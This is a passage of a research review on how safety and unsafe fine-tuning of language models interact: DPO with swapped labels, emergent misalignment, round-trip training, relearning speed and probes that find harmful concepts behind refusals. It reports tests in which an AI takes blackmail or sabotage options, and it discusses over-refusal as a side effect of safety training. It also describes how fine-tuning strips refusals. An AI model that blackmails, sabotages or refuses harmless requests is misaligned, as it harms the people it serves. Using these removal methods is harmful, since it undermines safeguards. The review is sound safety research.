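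Each run seems to have moved the models' outputs toward its own dataset more than away from the opposite one. This makes an exact reversal harder, because if three models with different habits become nearly indistinguishable, no single further change to their outputs can return each to its starting point. Only differences that remain in the weights could distinguish them. Some of the convergence may come from the scoring scale, however, because models that score near the top of any category have little room to differ.

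Restoring safety seemed to reduce general ability more than removing it did. The four original models averaged 74.7 on tests of knowledge, math, reading and common sense. Four of the methods for removing safety left the average between 73.6 and 75.7, while the other two lowered it to 68.5 and 69.9. When used to restore safety, DPO noticeably lowered Llama 3.1's scores but hardly affected Gemma 2's.

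The difference in performance loss between removing and restoring safety is less clear than it looks. Two of the four methods that barely reduced performance had also barely weakened safety. Part of the loss with the other two came from formatting: on the reading test, 22 percent of one Llama version's outputs did not follow the required layout and counted as errors. The evidence that restoring safety reduces performance more comes mainly from one model, and the data also differed. Removing safety can also reduce performance noticeably. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) found that fine-tuning that weakened the safety of six models also lowered their helpfulness scores by an average of 13.4 percent and increased hallucinations.

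### What a model learns from swapped preferences

DPO offers a cleaner comparison, since swapping the labels changes nothing else in the data. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the distribution that minimizes the DPO loss when the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt are drawn independently:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

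Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of preferred and rejected answers in the data. Swapping the labels inverts the fraction. As in the earlier log-linear case, this exactly reverses the changes in log-odds, but not the changes in probability.

Suppose a model refuses a request 98 percent of the time and gives one particular unsafe answer 0.01 percent of the time. The refusal is 20 times as common among the preferred answers as among the rejected ones, the unsafe answer is 20 times as common among the rejected ones, and every other answer is equally common in both. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives these percentages:

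| Answer | Start | Original labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 98 | 99.9 | 69 |
| The unsafe answer | 0.01 | less than 0.0001 | 2.8 |
| Anything else | 1.99 | 0.1 | 28 |

Training multiplies the odds of the refusal against the unsafe answer by 400 with the original labels and divides them by 400 with the swapped ones. But with swapped labels, most of the probability that the refusal loses goes to answers that have no preference label. Developers usually set $\beta$ to 0.1 or less, which makes the ideal distribution far more extreme, but real training can stop well before reaching it.

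Something similar may have happened to Gemma 2. Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into words as if they came from its last layer. For one unsafe question, the later layers of the original model produced words such as "sorry". After DPO toward unsafe answers, they produced hesitant words such as "not" and "sure". DPO had weakened the refusal without producing the unsafe answer. After training with the method that included SFT, the layers produced words from the unsafe answer itself. This evidence is limited because it comes from one question, but it is consistent with the calculation.

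### Do preferred or rejected answers matter more?

Pan and colleagues conclude that preferred answers matter more than rejected ones in DPO, which suggests that swapping the two would not simply reverse the effect of training. They trained a Llama-based model with 8 billion weights on prompts that each had five answers, ranked by quality, and varied either the preferred or the rejected answer while keeping the other fixed. The scores below are from AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation on which the model scored 12.7 before DPO.

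| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Improving the preferred answer from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answer from high to worst quality added 2.9. In another comparison that kept the preferred answers the same, nearly doubling the quality gap within each pair added 1.4 points.

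Cho and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the rejected answers dominate. They trained a model with half a billion weights on 1 percent of a preference dataset for 100 passes. Both the preferred and the rejected answers became less likely, the rejected ones faster, so probability must have shifted to answers outside the data. In a toy problem with four possible answers per prompt, DPO likewise failed to suppress some answers that did not appear in any pair.

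Both findings can be true because Cho and colleagues tracked which probabilities move during training, while Pan and colleagues measured how data quality affects the finished model. DPO could work mostly by lowering the probability of rejected answers, even if how bad those answers are has little effect on the finished model. The settings also differ a great deal, since 100 passes over a small sample give far more opportunity to lower the probability of the same answers.

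According to one theorem by Pan and colleagues, DPO does not change the probability of an answer that never appears in the data, which conflicts with this picture. The theorem could hold if training adjusted each answer's probability separately, but in a language model all answers share the same weights and their probabilities must sum to 1. In the table of swapped labels above, answers without a preference rose from 2 to 28 percent.

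The two accounts predict different results when the preferred and rejected answers are swapped. If the preferred answers matter most, a model trained toward safety should produce text like the safe answers, and one trained the other way should produce text like the unsafe answers. The two models would differ in whatever distinguishes those texts, including length and variety. If the rejected answers matter most, each model should move away from one kind of text without necessarily adopting the other. A model trained against refusals might hesitate, change the subject or produce nonsense. Researchers could distinguish these outcomes by tracking safe answers, unsafe answers and everything else separately. Neither paper tests this, because both evaluate general abilities rather than safety.

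If a model's own outputs were used as the rejected answers, training toward safe answers and training toward unsafe ones would no longer give opposite updates, even at the first step, because both runs would reject the model's own text. Pan and colleagues show that DPO with such rejected answers behaves approximately like SFT on the preferred answers, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In their experiments, the two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2.

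### Narrow bad data with broad effects

Opposite datasets can also differ in how far their effects spread. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, the broad harm that follows training on insecure code. When Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, they also trained models on secure code, which did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Their other control, the educational framing, suggested that apparent intent matters as well as the text, although that framing did not help in Nadaf's later experiments.

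The secure-code control can't show whether good training spreads as widely as bad training, because a chat model that almost never gives harmful answers to ordinary questions has almost no room to improve. Training on secure code could have broad good effects that the test would miss.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) come closer to a paired test. They built two training sets from the same chemistry questions on a public forum, one with the answers readers rated highest and the other with the answers they rated lowest. Training on either set made a model broadly misaligned, though the effect was larger with the low-rated answers.

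The even effect, which the two runs shared, was larger than the odd effect, which reversed. For example, if the low-rated answers had lowered an alignment score by 20 points and the high-rated ones by 8, the shared part would be −14 points and the reversing part 6. The shared part may have little to do with chemistry or answer quality, because forum posts differ in style from a chat model's usual answers, and any narrow fine-tuning might erode earlier safety training. The high-rated answers demonstrated good chemistry, not ethical behavior, so the result doesn't show that training on safe answers would also cause misalignment.

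The same study suggests why narrow data have broad effects. The researchers compared the shifts that fine-tuning caused in a model's activations on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. They could reconstruct the shifts on individual test prompts from 128 directions taken from the shifts on training prompts, with cosines of about 0.7 to 0.9. Training on a narrow topic therefore changed how the model processed other topics in broadly similar ways. The comparison covered only harmful datasets, so it doesn't establish whether the effects of safe data spread through the same directions.

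The misaligned models also behaved differently from the pretrained model. On two large sets of questions, the pretrained and misaligned models' typical harmlessness scores usually differed. Their average scores for each question had a correlation of about 0.30, which accounts for about 9 percent of the variation between questions. So some of the harmful behavior may come from pretraining, but most of the pattern has other causes.

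### Does good training spread as widely?

Anthropic tested the effect of narrow examples of good behavior on a Claude model that still had room to improve. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests built on fictional situations in which an AI has a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmail or sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22 percent of the time, averaged over three such tests. The researchers then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples of an AI not taking that option in situations that closely resembled the tests, but the rate fell only to 15 percent.

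The answers' discussion of the choice mattered more. When the researchers trained on responses that discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on conversations in which the AI advises a user facing a dilemma achieved the same improvement as the best of the similar examples, with one twenty-eighth as much text. It also led to better behavior on a broader automated assessment, although the AI in these conversations never has to act. The results depended on the quality of the responses, which Claude rewrote in a final step to fit its constitution, a document that describes how it should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

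Good training can have broad effects, but examples of good behavior alone may not be enough to produce them. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the blackmail test, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Lindsey (2026) likewise writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

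The effects of training on bad examples may generalize more easily because bad examples say more about what kind of character would produce them. Suppose a model's answers come from a mixture of two characters, a conscientious one with 95 percent of the weight and a malicious one with 5 percent. The conscientious character writes insecure code without warning the user 1 percent of the time, and the malicious one does so 50 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, one insecure example raises the malicious character's weight from 5 to 72 percent, while one secure example lowers it only from 5 to 2.6 percent. If a teacher asks for insecure code, both characters might provide it, so the example would hardly change the weights.

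This calculation is only an analogy for gradient descent, but it fits several of the findings above, including the benefit of explanations. Even a malicious character might decline to blackmail someone, but it would be less likely to give sincere ethical reasons. The analogy doesn't explain why the educational framing didn't help in Nadaf's experiments, or why training on highly rated chemistry answers caused misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also caution that explanations in terms of characters, or "personas", may be more correlational than mechanistic.

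If the starting mixture matters, the same training data should affect differently prepared models in different ways. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Before alignment training, they trained models on documents about a specification of how the model should behave. Two models given identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had described. How far a dataset's effects spread, and in what direction, therefore depends on the model's earlier training as well as on the dataset.

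There is also evidence that good training does not always stay narrow. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods also reduced misbehavior in longer simulated conversations and on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for. But the agents searched through many methods and data sources to achieve this, whereas emergent misalignment appeared without anyone looking for it. A fair comparison would give both directions the same amount of search and start from a model whose scores could move equally far either way.

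### Refusing too much and complying too much

The two training directions also have side effects on different requests. Training toward refusal can make a model decline harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal, while training toward compliance makes it answer harmful requests. In a simple model, two exactly opposite changes can look unequal when a test includes only one kind of request.

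Suppose a model scores each request by how harmful it seems and refuses if the score exceeds a threshold, initially 1.5. The scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones.

| Change | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 7% |
| Threshold lowered to 0.5 | 99% | 31% |
| Threshold raised to 2.5 | 69% | 1% |
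| Center for harmful requests moved to 4, threshold at 2 | 98% | 2% |

Moving the threshold by one in either direction has symmetrical effects across both columns. On harmful requests alone, safe training seems to gain 6 points and unsafe training seems to lose 24, but safe training also raises the refusal rate on harmless requests by 24 points. The last row shows a different kind of safe training, which makes the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones and so reduces both errors. The opposite training would increase both. Lowering the threshold and improving the model's ability to distinguish requests give almost the same refusal rate on harmful requests, so we can't tell from that rate alone which one a training run has done.

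A model that refused everything would be rated perfectly safe by Zhang and colleagues' unsafety score. Their tests of general ability would catch a model that refused math problems, but not one that refused to explain how to kill a process on a computer. The results therefore don't show how much of the restored safety came from better judgment and how much from a lower threshold for refusing.

Training on MisQA's refusals can make a model more likely to refuse harmless questions too, because nothing in the loss discourages this. Zhang and colleagues note that the developer of Llama 3.1 included borderline examples in its safety training to limit such false refusals. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues suspect that narrow safety data could also weaken safety on other subjects if a model learns patterns of refusal that fit only one subject, but they haven't tested this.

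Safe training can make a model refuse harmless requests unnecessarily. Unsafe training has no equivalent effect on refusals of these requests, because a chat model already answers nearly all of them. It can instead lead the model to include dangerous advice in its answers, as in emergent misalignment, and a count of refusals would miss this change.

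## Experiments that train a model one way and then back

Researchers test whether safe training undoes unsafe training, or the reverse, by training a model one way, training it back, and comparing the result with the original model. Comparing the two kinds of training side by side can't show this. A model that behaves as it did before may still respond differently to further training, so some of the most informative experiments add a third stage, in which researchers repeat the first kind of training and see how fast it works.

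### Is going back easier than going forward?

Ji and colleagues tested this by splitting a fine-tuning dataset into three equal parts, training a base model on one part after another, and saving a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each part. They then collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts. They counted training the first checkpoint on the second one's answers as a step forward, and training the second on the first one's answers as a step back.

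The backward step had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three datasets, three Llama models and three pairs of checkpoints. With safe data and Llama2-7B, for example, the loss between the first two checkpoints was 0.2730 for the backward step and 0.2809 for the forward step. Ji and colleagues conclude that pretrained models resist alignment and tend to keep their original distribution.

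Chance is an unlikely explanation for 27 results in the same direction, even though many of them share a checkpoint. But a lower loss doesn't have to mean an easier trip, because each loss is an average over different text. If $q$ is the distribution of the answers and $p$ is the model in training, the loss has two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\log p(y) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first part of the loss is the entropy of the answers, or how varied they are, which training cannot reduce. The second part measures how far the model still is from its target. For example, if the first checkpoint gives one answer 95 percent of the time and another 5 percent, a model that imitates it perfectly has a loss of 0.20. If the second checkpoint splits them 80 to 20, a model that imitates it perfectly has a loss of 0.50. The backward step would seem much easier, even though both models match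 their targets exactly.

For Llama2-7B and safe data, an entropy difference of 0.008 would be enough to explain the gap. Subtracting each checkpoint's loss on its own answers would correct for this.

The second checkpoint has also had twice as much fine-tuning as the first, so it may be better at predicting any answers in the style of the dataset, including the first checkpoint's. One could check this by training both checkpoints on the same new text and comparing their losses. All three checkpoints come from a single run that trained the model toward one kind of answer, so the experiment doesn't involve opposite data.

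### How fast the first training wears off

Ji and colleagues did use opposite data in their second experiment. They trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples from BeaverTails and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and then negative film reviews. Safety (or positivity) dropped quickly at first and then leveled off. The models trained on the largest number of safe examples started out safest, lost safety fastest, and ended up less safe than the others.

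One would expect a model that starts with a higher score to fall faster. Suppose two models score 90 and 70, and every 100 unsafe examples halve the gap between each score and 30. After the first 100 examples, the models score 60 and 50, so the first has lost 30 points and the second only 20, even though both follow the same rule. Under that rule, however, the first model would always score higher than the second.

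A head start can't explain why the safest models ended up less safe. The mixture of datasets behind the elasticity theorem can't explain it either, because adding safe examples to a mixture can only raise its share of safe answers. One possible explanation is that the first stage also teaches the model the format of the data. The unsafe examples have the same format, so a model with more practice with that format might learn more from each of them.

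Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights and found that the larger ones fell faster at first. Versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, also fell faster at first if they had seen more pretraining text. Both results fit the idea that pretraining pulls a model back, but larger and better-trained models may also learn more from a given number of examples, whatever they teach. The larger Qwen models did respond more strongly to both positive and negative data. Teaching all the models an unrelated task would show how much of the difference comes from faster learning in general.

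Huang and colleagues ran longer sequences of training with three base models. In the safety version, they trained on safe answers to BeaverTails prompts and then on the dataset's unsafe answers. The safe answers came from a newer model, Qwen3-8B, because the base models had learned BeaverTails' own safe answers poorly. In the misalignment version, they trained on harmful or incorrect advice and then on good advice. A third version used positive and negative film reviews, in both orders.

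In every version, the second stage quickly returned the models to their original behavior. Misaligned models became aligned again within a few steps of training on good advice, so bad behavior was no more durable than good behavior. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had already reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to realign an emergently misaligned model.

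Ji and colleagues say that longer training in the first stage speeds up the return, while Huang and colleagues saw a rapid return regardless of how long the first stage lasted. The two groups seem to disagree, but part of the disagreement may be about what counts as fast. If one model's score falls from 95 to 50 in 200 steps and another's falls from 80 to 50 in the same 200 steps, both take equally long to return, but the first loses 50% more points per step.

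This doesn't explain why the safest models ended up less safe. Part of the reason may be that the two groups scored safety differently. Huang and colleagues measure the share of safe answers, which can't fall below zero. Ji and colleagues average a score for how harmful each answer is, and that average can keep getting worse after nearly every answer has become unsafe. Scoring the same models both ways would show whether the difference in measures is responsible.

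### Narrow training data

Huang and colleagues also tested their prediction that a model trained on less varied answers reverts faster. They made four sets of safe answers to the same harmful prompts. In the least varied set, every answer was the same one-sentence refusal. The second set used ten such sentences, the third used answers by Qwen3-8B, and the fourth and most varied contained those answers rewritten in ten styles, such as poetic or technical.

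Models trained on less varied answers ended the first stage less safe and lost that safety faster in the second, even when compared at the same safety score. This held whether the second stage used unsafe answers or ordinary instructions. The result matches the theory, but the sets differ in more than variety. A full answer by Qwen3-8B is longer than a stock refusal and can address the particular request, so it gives the model more to learn from. Comparing one fixed sentence with ten is fairer because all of them are short.

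Another limitation is that the models were trained and tested on the same prompts, the full HEx-PHI set of harmful requests. The scores therefore measure how long models keep refusing requests they were trained on, and varied answers might help less with new requests.

### The same score with a different history

In the third stage, Huang and colleagues trained on the first stage's data again. To make the comparison fair, they started from the point in the second stage where the model's score was closest to the original model's. For safety and sentiment, the two scores had to be within half a percentage point of each other. For misalignment, they allowed three points because that test has only 44 prompts.

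For safety, sentiment and misalignment, models with a longer first stage relearned the behavior faster, although all the models started the third stage with nearly the same score. A model trained out of misalignment can therefore become misaligned again after only a few steps of harmful training.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether the first stage had left a trace in the models' probabilities. They measured the average log-probability per token that Gemma-2-2B assigned to the first stage's training answers at the matched points. Values closer to zero mean the model assigns the text a higher probability. The table shows averages over their three runs.

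| Steps in first stage | Safe answers | Harmful advice | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | −1.38 | −2.33 | −2.99 |
| 128 | −1.15 | −2.16 | −2.88 |
| 256 | −1.11 | −2.19 | −2.87 |
| 512 | −1.07 | −2.10 | −2.87 |
| 1,024 | −1.04 | −2.14 | −2.86 |

The typical probability of a token in the safe answers rose from 25 percent in the original model to 35 percent after the longest round trip. Models with the same weights give the same probabilities, so the weights can't have returned to their original values. By Ji and colleagues' definition, this round trip counts as inverse alignment if the measure is the safety score and the tolerance is half a point, but it is far from meeting the definition if the measure is the probability of the first stage's answers.

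Some of the jump between the table's first two rows could come from the second stage, because the original model went through neither stage and the second stage also trains on answers to the same kind of prompt. A model that had gone through only the second stage would be a better baseline for measuring the trace left by the first. The further rise from 128 to 1,024 steps is more convincing for the safe answers, where it appeared in all three runs. For harmful advice the trend is noisy.

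It is also unclear what the models retain. The answers in the table are the ones the models trained on, and the third stage draws on the same data again. A model could relearn quickly because it still has some tendency to be safe, or because it retains Qwen3-8B's phrasing. Using safe answers by a different writer in the third stage would help to separate these two explanations. If the head start disappeared, it would have come mostly from the retained phrasing.

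### Models that were once unsafe

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026, not the AsFT group) ask whether safety training removes the traces of earlier unsafe training. They used three Qwen1.5 models and 1,000 harmful prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe answer. They trained one copy of each model only on the safe answers, and another on the unsafe answers first and then on the safe ones.

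Each copy then complied, on average, with at most 0.4 percent of the 320 harmful requests in a test called HarmBench. Yang and colleagues next trained both on up to 1,000 unsafe examples, in the same order and with the same settings. The table shows the percentage of requests each copy then complied with, averaged over three runs.

| Model size | Safe only, after 200 examples | Unsafe then safe, after 200 | Safe only, after 1,000 | Unsafe then safe, after 1,000 |
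|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 18.5 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 29.6 |
| 4 billion | 32.9 | 44.8 | 40.7 | 41.0 |
| 7 billion | 43.3 | 47.3 | 45.8 | 51.5 |

The copies that had earlier been unsafe lost their safety faster. This was clearest in the 4-billion-parameter model, where the gap was 12 points after 200 examples, with runs varying by only one to three points, and had disappeared by 800 examples. In the largest model, the gap after 200 examples was four points, which is smaller than the variation between runs, although the gap was in the same direction at all five measurements.

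Because the scores are bounded, two copies that both comply with almost nothing may not be equally safe. If one complied with 0.1 percent of requests and the other with 0.001 percent, both would usually score zero on a test of 320 requests. But their log-odds would differ by 4.6, so a much smaller shift would make the first comply often.

The experiment also doesn't control for the amount of training. Yang and colleagues note that the two histories differ only in the first, unsafe stage, but that stage added more training as well as unsafe content. With the batch sizes they used, one pass through 1,000 examples takes about 250 updates for unsafe training and about 16 for safe training. Before the final test, one copy had therefore received about 266 updates and the other about 16. A third copy, trained for 250 updates on harmless answers and then given the same safe training, would show whether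 extra training alone has the same effect.

The unsafe answers in the final stage also appear to be the same 1,000 that the copies with earlier unsafe training had already seen, so some of the speed could come from remembering particular answers, as with relearning in Huang and colleagues' experiment. New unsafe answers to new prompts would be a stricter test. The safety training was also light, at only 16 updates, so the result may not carry over to models with much longer safety training.

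### Reading hazardous words behind a refusal

Yang and colleagues then looked for differences inside the safe copies before any further unsafe training. Their probe estimates how a small change in each layer's activations would affect the last layer, and uses this to list the 20 words those activations most favor. A separate language model, which wasn't told which copy it was judging, marked the words that named a harmful goal or a means to it, such as "phishing" for a question about deceiving people online.

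In the middle and later layers, the copies with an unsafe past had more of these words in their lists, even while they refused. The average difference was 0.07 words per list in the smallest and largest models and 0.11 in the 4-billion-parameter model, or about one extra word in every 9 to 15 lists. The difference was positive in 21 of the 24 combinations of model size and type of harm.

The size of the measured difference depends on the probe, though its sign is fairly stable. On a single run, a simpler probe that reads the activations directly found no difference in the smallest model and a difference about a third to a half as large in the others. Applying one shared translation to both copies made the difference larger in all three.

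The wording of the refusals could also contribute, because the probe reads each copy at four points in its own answer. A refusal that repeats the topic of the request would lead the model to represent related words more strongly than a bare apology would. Running the probe on both copies with the same refusal text would remove this difference. The extra 250 updates are a concern here too, because a model that has just been trained to write about these topics might keep the vocabulary without becoming any more likely to help.

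### Restoring refusal with a few examples

Safety can also be lost without unsafe data, and restoring it may then take very little training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave chat versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 further safety training, after which the models complied with none of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI. After full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions, a Llama model that had received 256 extra safety examples complied with 85.7 percent of the requests, and one that had received 10,000 complied with 59.6 percent.

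Ten safety examples brought compliance back to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary instructions, 50 safety examples were enough. Safety took far fewer examples to restore than to remove, but we can't tell from these counts whether it is easier to regain than to lose, because the two kinds of examples aren't opposites. The safety examples teach refusal directly, while the ordinary instructions never mention it.

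Guo and colleagues infer that the fine-tuned models still knew what is harmful and had only lost the link between that knowledge and refusing. The quick recovery fits this, but refusing is also easy to learn from scratch. The right comparison is a model that never had safety training. If ten examples made that model refuse too, the recovery would be little evidence of what the fine-tuned models had kept.

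Starting the model's answer with "I'm sorry" also lowered compliance, from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in one Llama model and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the other. Guo and colleagues argue that two words contain no knowledge about safety, so the knowledge must already be in the model. But an apology at the start of an answer also makes a refusal likely in ordinary text, so a model could continue it with a refusal without recognizing the request as harmful. The large difference between the two models is stronger evidence, because both received the same words. The model with more safety training seems to have kept more of that knowledge.

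They also copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the last layer's activation where the answer begins restored 96.9 percent of the gap between refusing and complying words. This doesn't show where the damage occurred, because the model computes the probabilities of its first word almost directly from that activation. Copying it would restore nearly everything wherever the change had come from.

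The safety repair fully restored refusals on the safety measure but recovered little of the lost general knowledge. The Llama model with 256 safety examples scored 66.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25 percent. Its score fell to 30.6 percent after training on 5,000 ordinary instructions and rose only to 32.7 percent after the repair. In the version with 10,000 safety examples, the repair lowered the score on a reading test from 66.5 to 55.8.

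Guo and colleagues don't report how often the repaired models refuse harmless requests, so over-refusal could account for some of the recovery.

### What the fine-tuned models still recognize

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, the study of 138 models described earlier, gives better support for the idea that fine-tuned models still recognize harmful requests. Its classifiers use activations from two positions, the last token of the request and the last token before the answer, which is part of the chat format.

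At the end of the request, the fine-tuned models separated harmful from harmless requests as well as the aligned models did. Just before the answer, the models whose refusals had weakened kept a median of 38 percent of the separation, compared with 87 percent in those that still refused. Harmful requests had moved toward the harmless ones, which had stayed in place. On a scale where the average harmless request is at 0 and the average harmful one is at 1, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on ordinary instructions moved a request for help robbing a bank from 1.02 to 0.52. Fine-tuning it on math problems left the request at 1.01, and the model still refused.

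This could explain why a few examples are enough to repair the model. If it still represents the request as harmful and only the step from that representation to the first word of the answer has changed, there is little to relearn. However, the evidence is correlational, and the study doesn't establish whether the surviving distinction can be used to restore refusal. Base models can also already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, according to the study. The surviving distinction may therefore come from pretraining, in which case it doesn't show that any safety training remains.

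In the runs that ended with weaker refusals, the separation before the answer had fallen by half after 25 of the 200 training steps, which was close to its final level. Compliance with harmful requests had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points by then. Anyone who judges a model by its answers can therefore underestimate how far it has changed internally.

### Repeating the trip

Zhang and colleagues repeatedly weakened and then restored models' safety. Over successive rounds, both weakening and restoring it became harder, and the models' general ability declined.

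This would not happen if each round of training simply pulled the model toward its target. Suppose a fully safe model is at −1, a fully unsafe one is at +1, and each round covers three quarters of the remaining distance to its target. Starting from −1, the model moves to 0.50, then −0.63, 0.59 and −0.60, and then alternates between 0.60 and −0.60 indefinitely. The first repair doesn't fully restore the original safety, but later repairs get no harder, and later attacks work slightly better than the first.

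Something else must therefore change over the rounds. It may be the decline in general ability, since a damaged model may learn less from any training and may be unable to give either a useful unsafe answer or a sensible refusal. It may also be the accumulation of merged LoRA changes. Each side also uses its own data, so neither removes exactly what the other added, and the remainder can build up.

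This result and Huang and colleagues' finding that models relearn a behavior faster the second time could both be true, although they seem to conflict. Huang and colleagues measured speed from matched starting scores over one repetition, reusing the same data and training all the weights. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each side got over several rounds, mostly using LoRA or similar methods. A model could learn faster at the start of each successive round and still finish further from the goal. Recording the full learning curve in every round, not just the final score, would show whether this happens.
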